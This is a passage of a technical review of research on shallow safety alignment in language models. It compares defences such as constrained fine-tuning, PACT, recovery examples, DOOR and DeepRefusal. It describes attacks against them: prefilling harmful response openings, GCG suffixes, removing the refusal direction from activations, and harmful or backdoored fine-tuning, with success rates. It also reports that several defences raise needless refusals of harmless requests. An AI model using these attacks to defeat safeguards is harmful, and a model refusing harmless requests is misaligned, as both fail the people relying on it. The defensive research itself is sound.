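Harmful examples might change the model in the same direction as benign ones, but more strongly. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety after both kinds of training as forgetting, and reports that it was worse in Llama-2 and Mistral models when the data contained harmful examples. On this view, warm-up offsets the smaller change caused by benign data but not the larger one caused by harmful data.

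The amount of training that warm-up removes doesn't explain this well. Raising the learning rate linearly over 10 updates removes the equivalent of about five full-sized updates. The harmful run had around 50, and in the team's earlier experiment six were enough to bring the ASR to 87.9%, so it isn't surprising that warm-up failed there. But the SAMSum run had more than 600, so losing five should hardly matter if the damage depended only on the total amount of training, yet the ASR fell by more than four fifths. The damage seems to depend on how abrupt the first updates are.

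A likely reason is that complying with harmful requests directly lowers the loss on harmful data but not on SAMSum. Training on harmful data will therefore keep pushing the model towards compliance, whether it starts quickly or slowly. A model trained on SAMSum can learn to write summaries and still refuse harmful requests, and smaller early steps apparently make that outcome more likely.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, also found that the damage from benign data depends on the learning rate. They fine-tuned on benign examples selected for their tendency to weaken safety. At learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, harmfulness rose and then plateaued, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple protection.

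Both kinds of training could still change the same predictions. Harmful data may make the opening words of a refusal less likely because it is meant to make the model comply, and benign data may make the same words less likely by accident.

The results for individual datasets don't divide neatly into harmful and benign, either. The constraint alone removed 87% of the ASR on SQL Create Context, about the same share as for the backdoor, but only 1% on SAMSum and 12% on the obedient-agent conversations. Those conversations contain nothing toxic but train the model to comply. Warm-up helped with them more than with harmful examples but less than with SAMSum. This looks more like a range of pressures than one mechanism for harmful data and another for benign data.

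A fairer test would use benign and harmful runs that do equal damage without the constraint. After warm-up, SAMSum had raised the ASR only 2.3 points above the aligned model's, so there was almost no increase for the constraint to prevent. The high-risk Dolly examples described earlier raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B to 91.0%, so any effect of the constraint would be much easier to detect with them.

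### The contrast in newer models

An and colleagues also tested two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B without warm-up and Gemma-3-4B with it. The table gives the ASR after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, constrained | SAMSum, ordinary | SAMSum, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.8% | 25.2% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 10.1% | 24.8% | 15.8% |
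| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 15.4% |

In all three models, the constraint removed at least 70% of the ASR after harmful training but no more than 36% after training on SAMSum. The difference between harmful and benign data is therefore not specific to Llama-2.

The benefit of warm-up may depend on the model, however. Gemma-3-4B had an attack success rate of 24.8% after ordinary training on SAMSum with warm-up, so warm-up does not always prevent the damage from benign data.

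The team's own defence leaves a similar gap. It compares each training token's probability under the aligned model and under a copy that the team deliberately made harmful, then suppresses learning on tokens that are much more probable under the harmful copy. After harmful training, the ASR was between 1.8% and 3.9% in the three models. After training on SAMSum, it was 2.1% in Llama-2 but 13.6% in Gemma-3 and 14.2% in Qwen2.5. Summaries presumably contain few such tokens, so the method can do little to prevent damage that is a side effect of training.

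Limiting the whole update, rather than particular tokens, also works better on benign data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Training all the weights raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, whereas with LoRA the rate was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%.

Wang, Shi and colleagues used LoRA for all their runs, including some on AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 AG News examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the HarmBench requests only from 7.0% to 8.0%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the ASR reached 93.0%.

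### A refusal signal that loses out

Guo and colleagues examined and altered a model's internal state after benign fine-tuning, whereas the interventions above change how a model trains. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, which brought its attack success rate to zero. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

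They looked at the position from which the model predicts the first token of its response. After each layer, they used the logit lens to convert the internal state into logits as if that layer were the last. The refusal margin is the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens, so it is positive when the top refusal token scores higher than the top compliance token.

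In the safety-trained model, the refusal logit grew through the late layers until it exceeded the compliance logit. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal logit still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher, so the model favoured compliance.

To test which layers mattered, the team took the fine-tuned model's internal state at this position and replaced it with the safety-trained model's state for the same prompt, one layer at a time. They measured the share of the lost margin that each replacement recovered:

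$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average refusal margin at the output, and "aligned" means the model after its extra safety training. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer state with the aligned model's recovered 96.9% of the lost margin. Doing the reverse made the aligned model's margin negative.

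Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the switch from refusal to compliance. The 96.9% figure is weak evidence for that, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow the final layer. That layer's state already contains the effects of every earlier layer, so copying it should recover almost the entire margin wherever the damage arose.

Replacements at earlier layers recovered less, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can turn a state that favours refusal into one that favours compliance. But those layers still had access to the fine-tuned model's own processing of the prompt, so they may not be solely responsible.

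The team also supports its claim about the final layers by measuring how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They argue that fine-tuning left the model with a fragile path from recognising harm to refusing.

The lost refusals could also have caused the rise. A less probable target produces a larger gradient, and fine-tuning had made refusals less probable. This wouldn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers, though, so the final layers may still be special in some way.

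Refusals also came back after training on a few safety examples. Ten examples returned the ASR to zero after the 100-example benign run, and 50 were enough after a run on 5,000 examples. This is consistent with the refusal signal having survived fine-tuning, but a model that refused every request would also have an ASR of zero. The team tested the recovered models' knowledge and reasoning, which doesn't show how often they refuse harmless requests.

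### Restoring only the opening words

If benign fine-tuning damages only the opening of a refusal, putting the opening back should restore safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting every response with "I'm sorry". They used the model described above and another version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had only 256 examples of extra safety training. Both models had been fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples.

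| Extra safety training | ASR without prefix | ASR with "I'm sorry" | Share of ASR removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 85.70% | 34.85% | 59% |
| About 10,000 examples | 59.60% | 2.12% | 96% |

In the model with more safety training, almost all the harm depended on how the response began. In the other model, more than a third of responses that began with an apology were still harmful.

The team sees the drop as a sign that the model kept its internal representation of what is unsafe, since it can't learn anything from a fixed prefix. But a refusal prefix also makes base models much safer, and they have had no safety training. The drop in the fine-tuned models could likewise come from a general tendency to continue a text the way it began. The logit lens results are better evidence that the refusal signal survived.

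The remaining 34.85% suggests that benign fine-tuning can change later tokens as well. Before fine-tuning, this model had an ASR of zero, so it presumably continued an apology with a refusal, whereas afterwards it often continued with harmful content. The rate is also higher than 16.4%, the worst result for any refusal prefix on the two base models, though the prefixes, models and judges differed.

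Some of the remainder may come from the wording of the refusal. "I'm sorry" can lead into sympathy or a brief caveat before an answer, as well as into a refusal. In the base models, longer and more explicit refusals led to far fewer harmful responses. Repeating the test with a more explicit refusal would show how much of the 34.85% reflects a change in later predictions.

Harmful training doesn't always leave more harmful behaviour than benign training when the opening tokens are protected. In the earlier experiment with imposed refusals, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers in only 6% of cases after one pass over 100 harmful examples. Guo and colleagues made five passes over their benign examples and used a vaguer prefix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But it suggests that how far into a response the change reaches depends on the intensity of training as well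 as on whether the examples are harmful.

### Protecting refusal words at every position

PACT, the defence that Wang, Shi and colleagues built, protects the 50 tokens they had linked to safety, such as "I" and "cannot", wherever they might appear. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{safety}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ft}}^{\text{safety}}\big)$$

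The two distributions cover only these 50 tokens. One comes from the model in training, and the other comes from the aligned model, with more weight on the tokens whose probabilities are highest relative to the base model's. PACT averages the penalty over every position in the answer, and the team set $\lambda$ to 3.

On a harmful training example, the aligned model's input includes both a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. This can make the model less likely to predict refusal words, and its predictions are then a poor guide for training. PACT therefore also runs the aligned model on the answer without the request and mixes the two sets of predictions. This correction is strongest near the start of the answer and fades later.

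The team compared PACT with constrained fine-tuning on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench.

| Model and ordinary task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews (SST-2) | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
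| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

PACT was safer in every case. It also let Qwen2.5-7B reach 80.9% on GSM8K, close to the 81.7% from ordinary fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning left the model at 56.0%, slightly below its starting score.

Constrained fine-tuning did much worse here than in the original Llama-2 experiment. These runs used five times as many harmful examples and, at a batch size of two, about 7,500 updates instead of 50. Since the constraint only slows changes, longer training may have overcome it, although the models and the training method also differed. The results also depend on the test. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, constrained fine-tuning had an attack success rate of 80.0% on HarmBench but 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

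PACT's advantage doesn't show that protecting words works better than protecting positions. The team added its components one at a time on AG News, again with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 tokens | 69.0% |
| With weights for each token | 51.5% |
| With predictions made without the request | 10.5% |
| With the correction fading after the opening | 13.5% |

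Choosing the 50 tokens lowered the ASR by only four points. Even with the weights, the penalty did slightly worse than constrained fine-tuning, which had an ASR of 45.5% in the same setting. By far the largest improvement came from giving the model a better reference on harmful examples.

PACT also depends partly on token position. During ordinary training, the logits of the 50 tokens fell sharply at the first four positions of the answer, and PACT prevented much of that fall. Applying the full correction to only the first eight tokens worked about as well as applying it to the first 128, so correcting the start of the answer was apparently enough for this part of the method.

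The experiments provide little evidence on whether PACT protects against benign data. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on AG News without harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage, raising the ASR on HarmBench from 7.0% to 8.0%. The ASR was 7.5% with the constraint and 6.0% with PACT.

A more basic limit of constrained fine-tuning is that it barely restricts changes to the model's predictions after the fifth token. Kazdan and colleagues showed that some harmful fine-tuning defeats protection limited to the opening tokens.

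## Teaching a model to refuse after the opening tokens

Constrained fine-tuning protects the start of a refusal, but it doesn't teach the model to switch to refusing once it has begun a harmful answer. Developers can train the aligned model to do this before anyone fine-tunes it further. A few hundred suitable examples are enough to make most prefilling attacks fail. Later methods combine these examples with other kinds of training, which usually brings a smaller gain and sometimes makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

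### Why ordinary safety training rarely gets past the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues point to the training data to explain why models rarely learn to refuse after a harmful opening. People write the target responses for supervised safety training, and nobody writing a good refusal would begin it with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each, so it could in principle lose points for continuing a harmful start. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful start. If it begins to comply once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 sampled responses give it only about ten chances to learn what to do next.

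Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains on complete harmful answers. Each example pairs a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, and the loss makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, showed that this pressure fades quickly. Let $r_s$ and $r_h$ be the factors by which training has multiplied the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. The gradient then carries the weight

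$$w = \frac{r_h^{\beta}}{r_s^{\beta} + r_h^{\beta}}$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls. At the start, $w$ is 0.5. Suppose training makes the refusal's opening 100 times more likely and the harmful answer's opening 100 times less likely, but leaves all later predictions alone. With $\beta = 0.5$, the team's setting, $w$ drops to about 0.01. A change to the opening alone has removed 98% of the pressure to change anything else.

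The measurements fit this. DPO changed the model mainly at the first few tokens. When a response had a harmful start, DPO made refusals less probable than in the original model.

### Two explanations for weak signals at later tokens

Refusals can run to hundreds of tokens, so ordinary safety data contain plenty of later tokens. Why does training on them change so little?

Bach and colleagues argue that a later position in itself weakens a token's gradient. A later token depends on more preceding text, which they think dilutes its gradient in the attention layers. An early token also becomes context for every token after it, so the computations behind it receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

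This account assumes that a longer context means a weaker gradient, which doesn't follow from how these models work. Every token passes through the same number of layers, attention links each position directly to all earlier ones, and the same weights serve every position. As evidence, the team shows that divergence from the base model and the number of base-favoured tokens both fall along the response, but both would also fall if later gradients were small for some other reason.

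Lyu and colleagues propose such a reason, that later tokens are easy to predict. They use the term "autoregressive consistency" for the tendency to continue a response as it began, and they prove a theorem about it. The main assumption is that, after some position, the base model gives each next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, in harmful answers as well as refusals.

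Write $p$ for the next-token probabilities and $A$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the logits. If $y_t$ is the token that actually comes next, then

$$\|A\|_F^2 \le 1 - p(y_t)^2 < 2\varepsilon$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, changing the logits hardly changes the probabilities. If the logits respond to the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The late tokens of a refusal then contribute little to training. The same bound applies in the middle of a harmful answer, so a model that gave a particular continuation high probability will still do so after a small update.

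The theorem extends this to $K$ updates with learning rate $\eta$. It assumes that the loss gradient never exceeds $G$ and that the relevant first and second derivatives are bounded. Late predictions stay within a distance $\delta$ of the base model's if

$$K\eta G \le \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\delta}-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the bounds on the derivatives.

Real base models are much less certain than the theorem requires. The team measured an average probability of around 0.5 for later tokens, which they call a "soft" version of their assumption. The squared norm of $A$ is at most 0.25 for any set of probabilities, so a bound of $2\varepsilon$ is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.125, and it adds nothing at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

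The condition on $K\eta G$ also limits in advance how far the weights can move. Lyu and colleagues assume that training has aligned the opening, so they don't prove that such a small movement could teach a model to refuse.

Their mechanism could still work in a weaker form. An average of 0.5 can include many tokens that are almost certain, such as the second half of a stock phrase, and these produce almost no gradient.

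The two explanations lead to different predictions about how easily a model can learn a refusal that starts late in a response. If position itself weakens the gradient, a refusal that begins at the 60th token should be hard to learn. If the gradient depends instead on how predictable the tokens are, the model should learn this refusal easily, because a refusal is very improbable at that point and improbable targets produce large gradients.

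### How recovery examples work

Qi, Panda and colleagues built a dataset of refusals that start late. Each item is a triplet of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training program supplies the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and trains the model to write the refusal next:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Start of the response | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
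| 0 | (nothing) | "I cannot fulfill your request…" |
| 5 | "Step 1: [harmful detail]" | "I cannot fulfill your request…" |
| 60 | [first 60 tokens of a harmful answer] | "I cannot fulfill your request…" |

The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to produce the harmful start. A harmful start followed by a refusal is incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model would be likely to supply such text.

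The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Recovery examples therefore make up about a tenth of the objective by weight.

The second term is meant to preserve the model's other behaviour. It uses harmless instructions $x'$ from Alpaca, with answers $y'$ that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote. Because the answers are the model's own, they keep its usual openings, unlike the summaries and database queries that weakened its refusals.

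The team fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat using 256 triplets. They couldn't repeat the model's original safety training with recovery examples included because Meta has not published the process. The experiment therefore tests whether a developer can add deeper refusals after safety training.

### What changed in Llama-2

After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. Prefilling tests showed that this change made the model safer. With 5, 10, 20 and 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.8%, 2.9%, 3.4% and 4.5%, compared with 42% to 57% before.

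The model refused after 40 harmful tokens almost as reliably as after five. This result is hard to reconcile with a gradient that decays with position, but it fits the idea that later tokens normally change little because they are predictable.

The training also helped against two attacks that don't supply the start of the response. GCG automatically searches for a string that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to open with agreement. The other attack samples many responses under different settings and looks for one that complies.

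| Attack | Test requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

GCG kept about half of its success on HEx-PHI. This may be because the string it adds stays in the prompt and can keep influencing the model after the opening, whereas prefilled text only affects how the response starts.

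The training slightly reduced the model's general quality. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval isn't designed to detect needless refusals, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous.

### Recovery examples or just more refusals?

The Llama-2 experiment added ordinary refusals as well as recovery examples, so extra safety training of any kind might have produced the gain. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat either on refusals alone or on refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens. When the response was prefilled with 25 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 75.3% after ordinary refusal training and 3.8% after recovery training.

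*Beyond Surface Alignment* includes a similar comparison on four models, using 2,000 harmful requests. It also measures needless refusals on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of requests that sound more dangerous than they are.

| Model | Prefilling ASR, unmodified | Prefilling ASR, ordinary refusals | Prefilling ASR, recovery examples | Needless refusals, ordinary refusals | Needless refusals, recovery examples |
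|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 28.5% |

Training on ordinary refusals gave little protection against prefilling attacks. It made the attacks more successful against Llama-2, perhaps because the training set also contained thousands of harmless conversations. Training on recovery examples cut the attack success rate to 3% or less in every model.

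They also had no consistent effect on needless refusals. Compared with ordinary refusal training, the rate fell in both Llama models and rose in Mistral and Gemma.

### Harmful text later in the response

Lyu and colleagues' recovery-trained model recovered less reliably when the harmful text was longer or came after a refusal. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8% with 25 harmful tokens prefilled and 20.9% with 100. When the response began with a refusal and then switched to harmful text partway through, the ASR ranged from 18.4% with 25 harmful tokens to 34.3% with 100.

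The team then trained the model to refuse in harder cases. For each refusal, they tried inserting a harmful passage at 32 random positions and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This reduced the ASR on interrupted refusals to between 2.7% and 5.9%.

The effect on ordinary prefilling varied by model. Results were slightly worse than with standard recovery examples in Llama-2 and clearly worse in Gemma-2-9B, where the ASR was 13.8% to 29.2% instead of 7.1% to 22.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harder cases made little difference with 25 or 50 harmful tokens prefilled, but they lowered the ASR from 20.6% to 10.9% with 75 tokens and from 29.0% to 23.1% with 100. A model seems to recover best from situations like those in its training, and situations can differ in more than how far into the response the harmful text appears.

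### Making the harmful answer less likely

Zhao and colleagues combine recovery examples with a second loss that directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer. They call the method dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR):

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

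Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Training pushes less against the harmful answer as that answer becomes less likely. Unlike in DPO, the refusal term keeps its full weight, so training continues to strengthen refusals even after they have become much more likely than the harmful answer.

A weighted version gives more weight to the most important refusal tokens, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is the fifth root of the ratio between its probability under a DPO-trained model and its probability under the reference model. A token that DPO has made 32 times as likely therefore gets a weight of 2.

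The table compares these methods on prefilling and on needless refusals in XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, prefilling ASR | Llama-3-8B, needless refusals | Gemma-2-2B, prefilling ASR | Gemma-2-2B, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% | 6.0% | 43.8% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 40.7% |
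| Weighted DOOR | 3.4% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 44.0% |

Recovery examples alone account for most of the protection. In Llama-3, weighted DOOR lowered the attack success rate by a further 3.7 points but raised needless refusals by 4.4 points. The refusal rates are useful only for comparisons within this study, because *ShallowDefend* reports a rate of just 10.0% on XSTest for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

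Zhao and colleagues suggest that the random length of the harmful start could cause some needless refusals. A short start may contain only a heading, so the model sometimes learns to refuse after harmless text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* always uses harmful starts of 20 to 25 tokens, which should make this less common.

The divergence profiles match the prefilling results. Models trained on recovery examples diverged from the original model much more than DPO-trained models did, and more evenly across later tokens. Weighted DOOR produced the largest divergence. These measurements used the training data, so they don't show how far the change carries over to new requests.

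### Removing the refusal direction during training

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tries to make refusals robust inside the network as well as along the response. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. The method estimates this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is now an activation, one can remove it with

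$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

An attacker with access to a model's activations may edit them to stop it from refusing. DeepRefusal makes the same edit during training, at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It selects each layer with probability $p$ and then each token in that layer with probability $p$, so $p = 0.5$ affects about a quarter of all layer and token combinations.

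The researchers combined this with recovery examples and varied $p$ in Llama-3-8B. The row for $p = 0$ is recovery examples alone.

| $p$ | Prefilling ASR | ASR when the attacker removes the direction | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

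Removing the direction during training protects against attackers who remove it later, and against some other attacks too. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the ASR from 50.0% to 2.0% for GCG and from 46.7% to zero for CodeAttack, which exploits weaker safety training on code. The edits add little protection against prefilling, because recovery examples had already reduced its ASR to 3.0%. With the activation edits but no recovery examples, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. Training a model to refuse despite damage at many layers evidently doesn't teach it to refuse later in a response.

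Compared with recovery examples alone, DeepRefusal at the recommended setting of 0.5 raised the rate of needless refusals by about nine percentage points in Llama-3 and two in Gemma, but lowered it from 43.0% to 21.5% in Llama-2 and from 36.0% to 8.5% in Mistral. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 6.89 before training to 6.28 with recovery examples and 5.94 with DeepRefusal.

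### Pushing away from the base model

Bach and colleagues' method, targeted completion, doesn't train the model to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal. It takes complete harmful answers, finds the 100 tokens at each position that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model, and penalises the square of their logits. At the same time, the model learns to imitate an artificial teacher with logits

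$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}$$

This teacher exaggerates the existing difference between the aligned and base models by a fifth.

The penalty doesn't quite work as the team intends, because squaring a logit pulls it towards zero from either side. This suppresses tokens with positive logits but promotes those with negative logits, so much of the benefit may come from the teacher.

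The team also found that base-favoured tokens became more frequent after training, and took this as confirmation that the method had worked. This conflicts with their view that a high count of these tokens is a sign of unfinished safety training.

The method did reduce prefilling, by very different amounts in different models:

| Model | Prefilling ASR before | Prefilling ASR after |
|---|---|---|
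| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Llama-2 scored 0.8% when trained with recovery examples. With 384 test prompts, the gap between 0.8% and 0.5% is a single response. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU hardly changed, but these benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

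Qwen3-8B can reason in writing before it answers. After targeted completion, 60.2% of its responses to prefilled requests included explicit reasoning about safety, up from 37.8%, and Bach and colleagues credit this reasoning with much of the improvement in safety. But after training, 85% of the responses with such reasoning were safe, compared with 82% of those without it, so the reasoning may have been another effect of the training rather than the cause of the improvement.

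### Models that reason before answering

When a model writes its reasoning first, its opening tokens may contain no decision about whether to refuse. In *ShallowDefend*, the decision comes after a written assessment of the request. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in this format, on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages.

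In one version, a simple rule rewards the model if the decision in its last turn matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. In the other, a separate model judges whether the reply is safe, and the trained model may also redirect a harmful request to something safer.

To see where the training had an effect, the researchers compared each trained model with the same model before training, using the same format for both. The divergence was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. It then faded much as it does after an ordinary refusal prefix, but the decisive tokens came later.

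They also compared both versions with the original model, which answers without this format. The divergences were high from the first token to the last. Even the untrained version showed this, so the pattern mostly reflects the change of format and is weak evidence about safety.

The written decision works much like a refusal prefix. Even before training, forcing the model to write "REFUSE" made every reply safe. Removing the decision from the format reduced safety more than any other change the team tried, and left the model less safe than the original against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less.

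Training made the models much safer, but they also refused many more harmless requests. The table gives the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and needless refusals on XSTest and XSB, another collection of harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | Safe responses | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
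| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward from a rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward from a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward from a rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward from a judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Needless refusals at least doubled on XSTest, and in Qwen3-8B the rule-based reward more than tripled them on both sets of prompts. The researchers nevertheless call the loss of helpfulness modest.

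A reasoning model can also cause harm by writing dangerous details in its reasoning before it refuses. *SAVeR²* therefore scores the whole response. After a warm-up on example reasoning that ends in a refusal, it trains the model by reinforcement learning with four scores, which measure whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful and safe advice.

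Because these scores depend on both the reasoning and the answer, training can improve them by changing predictions throughout the response. That may be why the trained model's divergence from its base model stayed high to the end on safety prompts. This high divergence doesn't show that the model could recover if someone inserted harmful text into its reasoning.

The method also tries to stop safety training from weakening the model's ability to reason. If $g_s$ is the gradient from the safety examples and $g_r$ the gradient from reasoning tasks, it replaces $g_s$ with

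$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

The method changes the safety update only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, by subtracting the part that would undo progress on reasoning. It is guaranteed to preserve that progress only for small updates, because it doesn't account for how the gradients change as the weights move.

The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that their method led to far fewer needless refusals than other safety methods for reasoning models. Their training mix includes harmless requests, which may have helped. In *ShallowDefend*, though, increasing the share of harmless conversations reduced needless refusals only slightly.

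## Does deeper safety survive further fine-tuning?

Training a model on recovery examples partly protects its safety behaviour from later fine-tuning. The Llama-2 model described above gave very few harmful answers after benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 55.2%. Even the benign result may overstate the protection, because after 50 updates on everyday instructions, a similar model lost most of its ability to refuse late in a response.

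### Fine-tuning the deepened Llama-2

Qi, Panda and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs on the deepened model (Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on recovery examples). The table compares its ASR on HEx-PHI with the original model's, both after ordinary fine-tuning and after constrained fine-tuning with warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Original, ordinary | Deepened, ordinary | Original, constrained | Deepened, constrained |
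|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Obedient agent | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

After fine-tuning on benign data, the deepened model's attack success rate was never above 3.8%, and it learned the tasks about as well as the original model did. After harmful training, its attack success rate was also lower than the original's, by 34 percentage points for harmful examples but only 11 for the backdoor.

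On benign data, warm-up alone provides much of the same benefit as deepening. Starting the training gently cut the original model's ASR on SAMSum to 3.8%, and the deepened model with warm-up scored 0.6%. Deepening therefore lowered ASR by 21 points without warm-up but only 3 with it. On the backdoor data with warm-up, the deepened model's ASR was slightly higher than the original's, at 83.6% against 80.5%.

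Combining recovery examples with the constraint did not consistently help either. With warm-up, the deepened and original models had almost the same attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without warm-up, the constraint limited ASR to 9.4% for the deepened model and 29.1% for the original.

The deepened model had also received about 160 further updates. The team didn't train a control model on ordinary refusals alone, so some of the protection may come from extra safety training in general.

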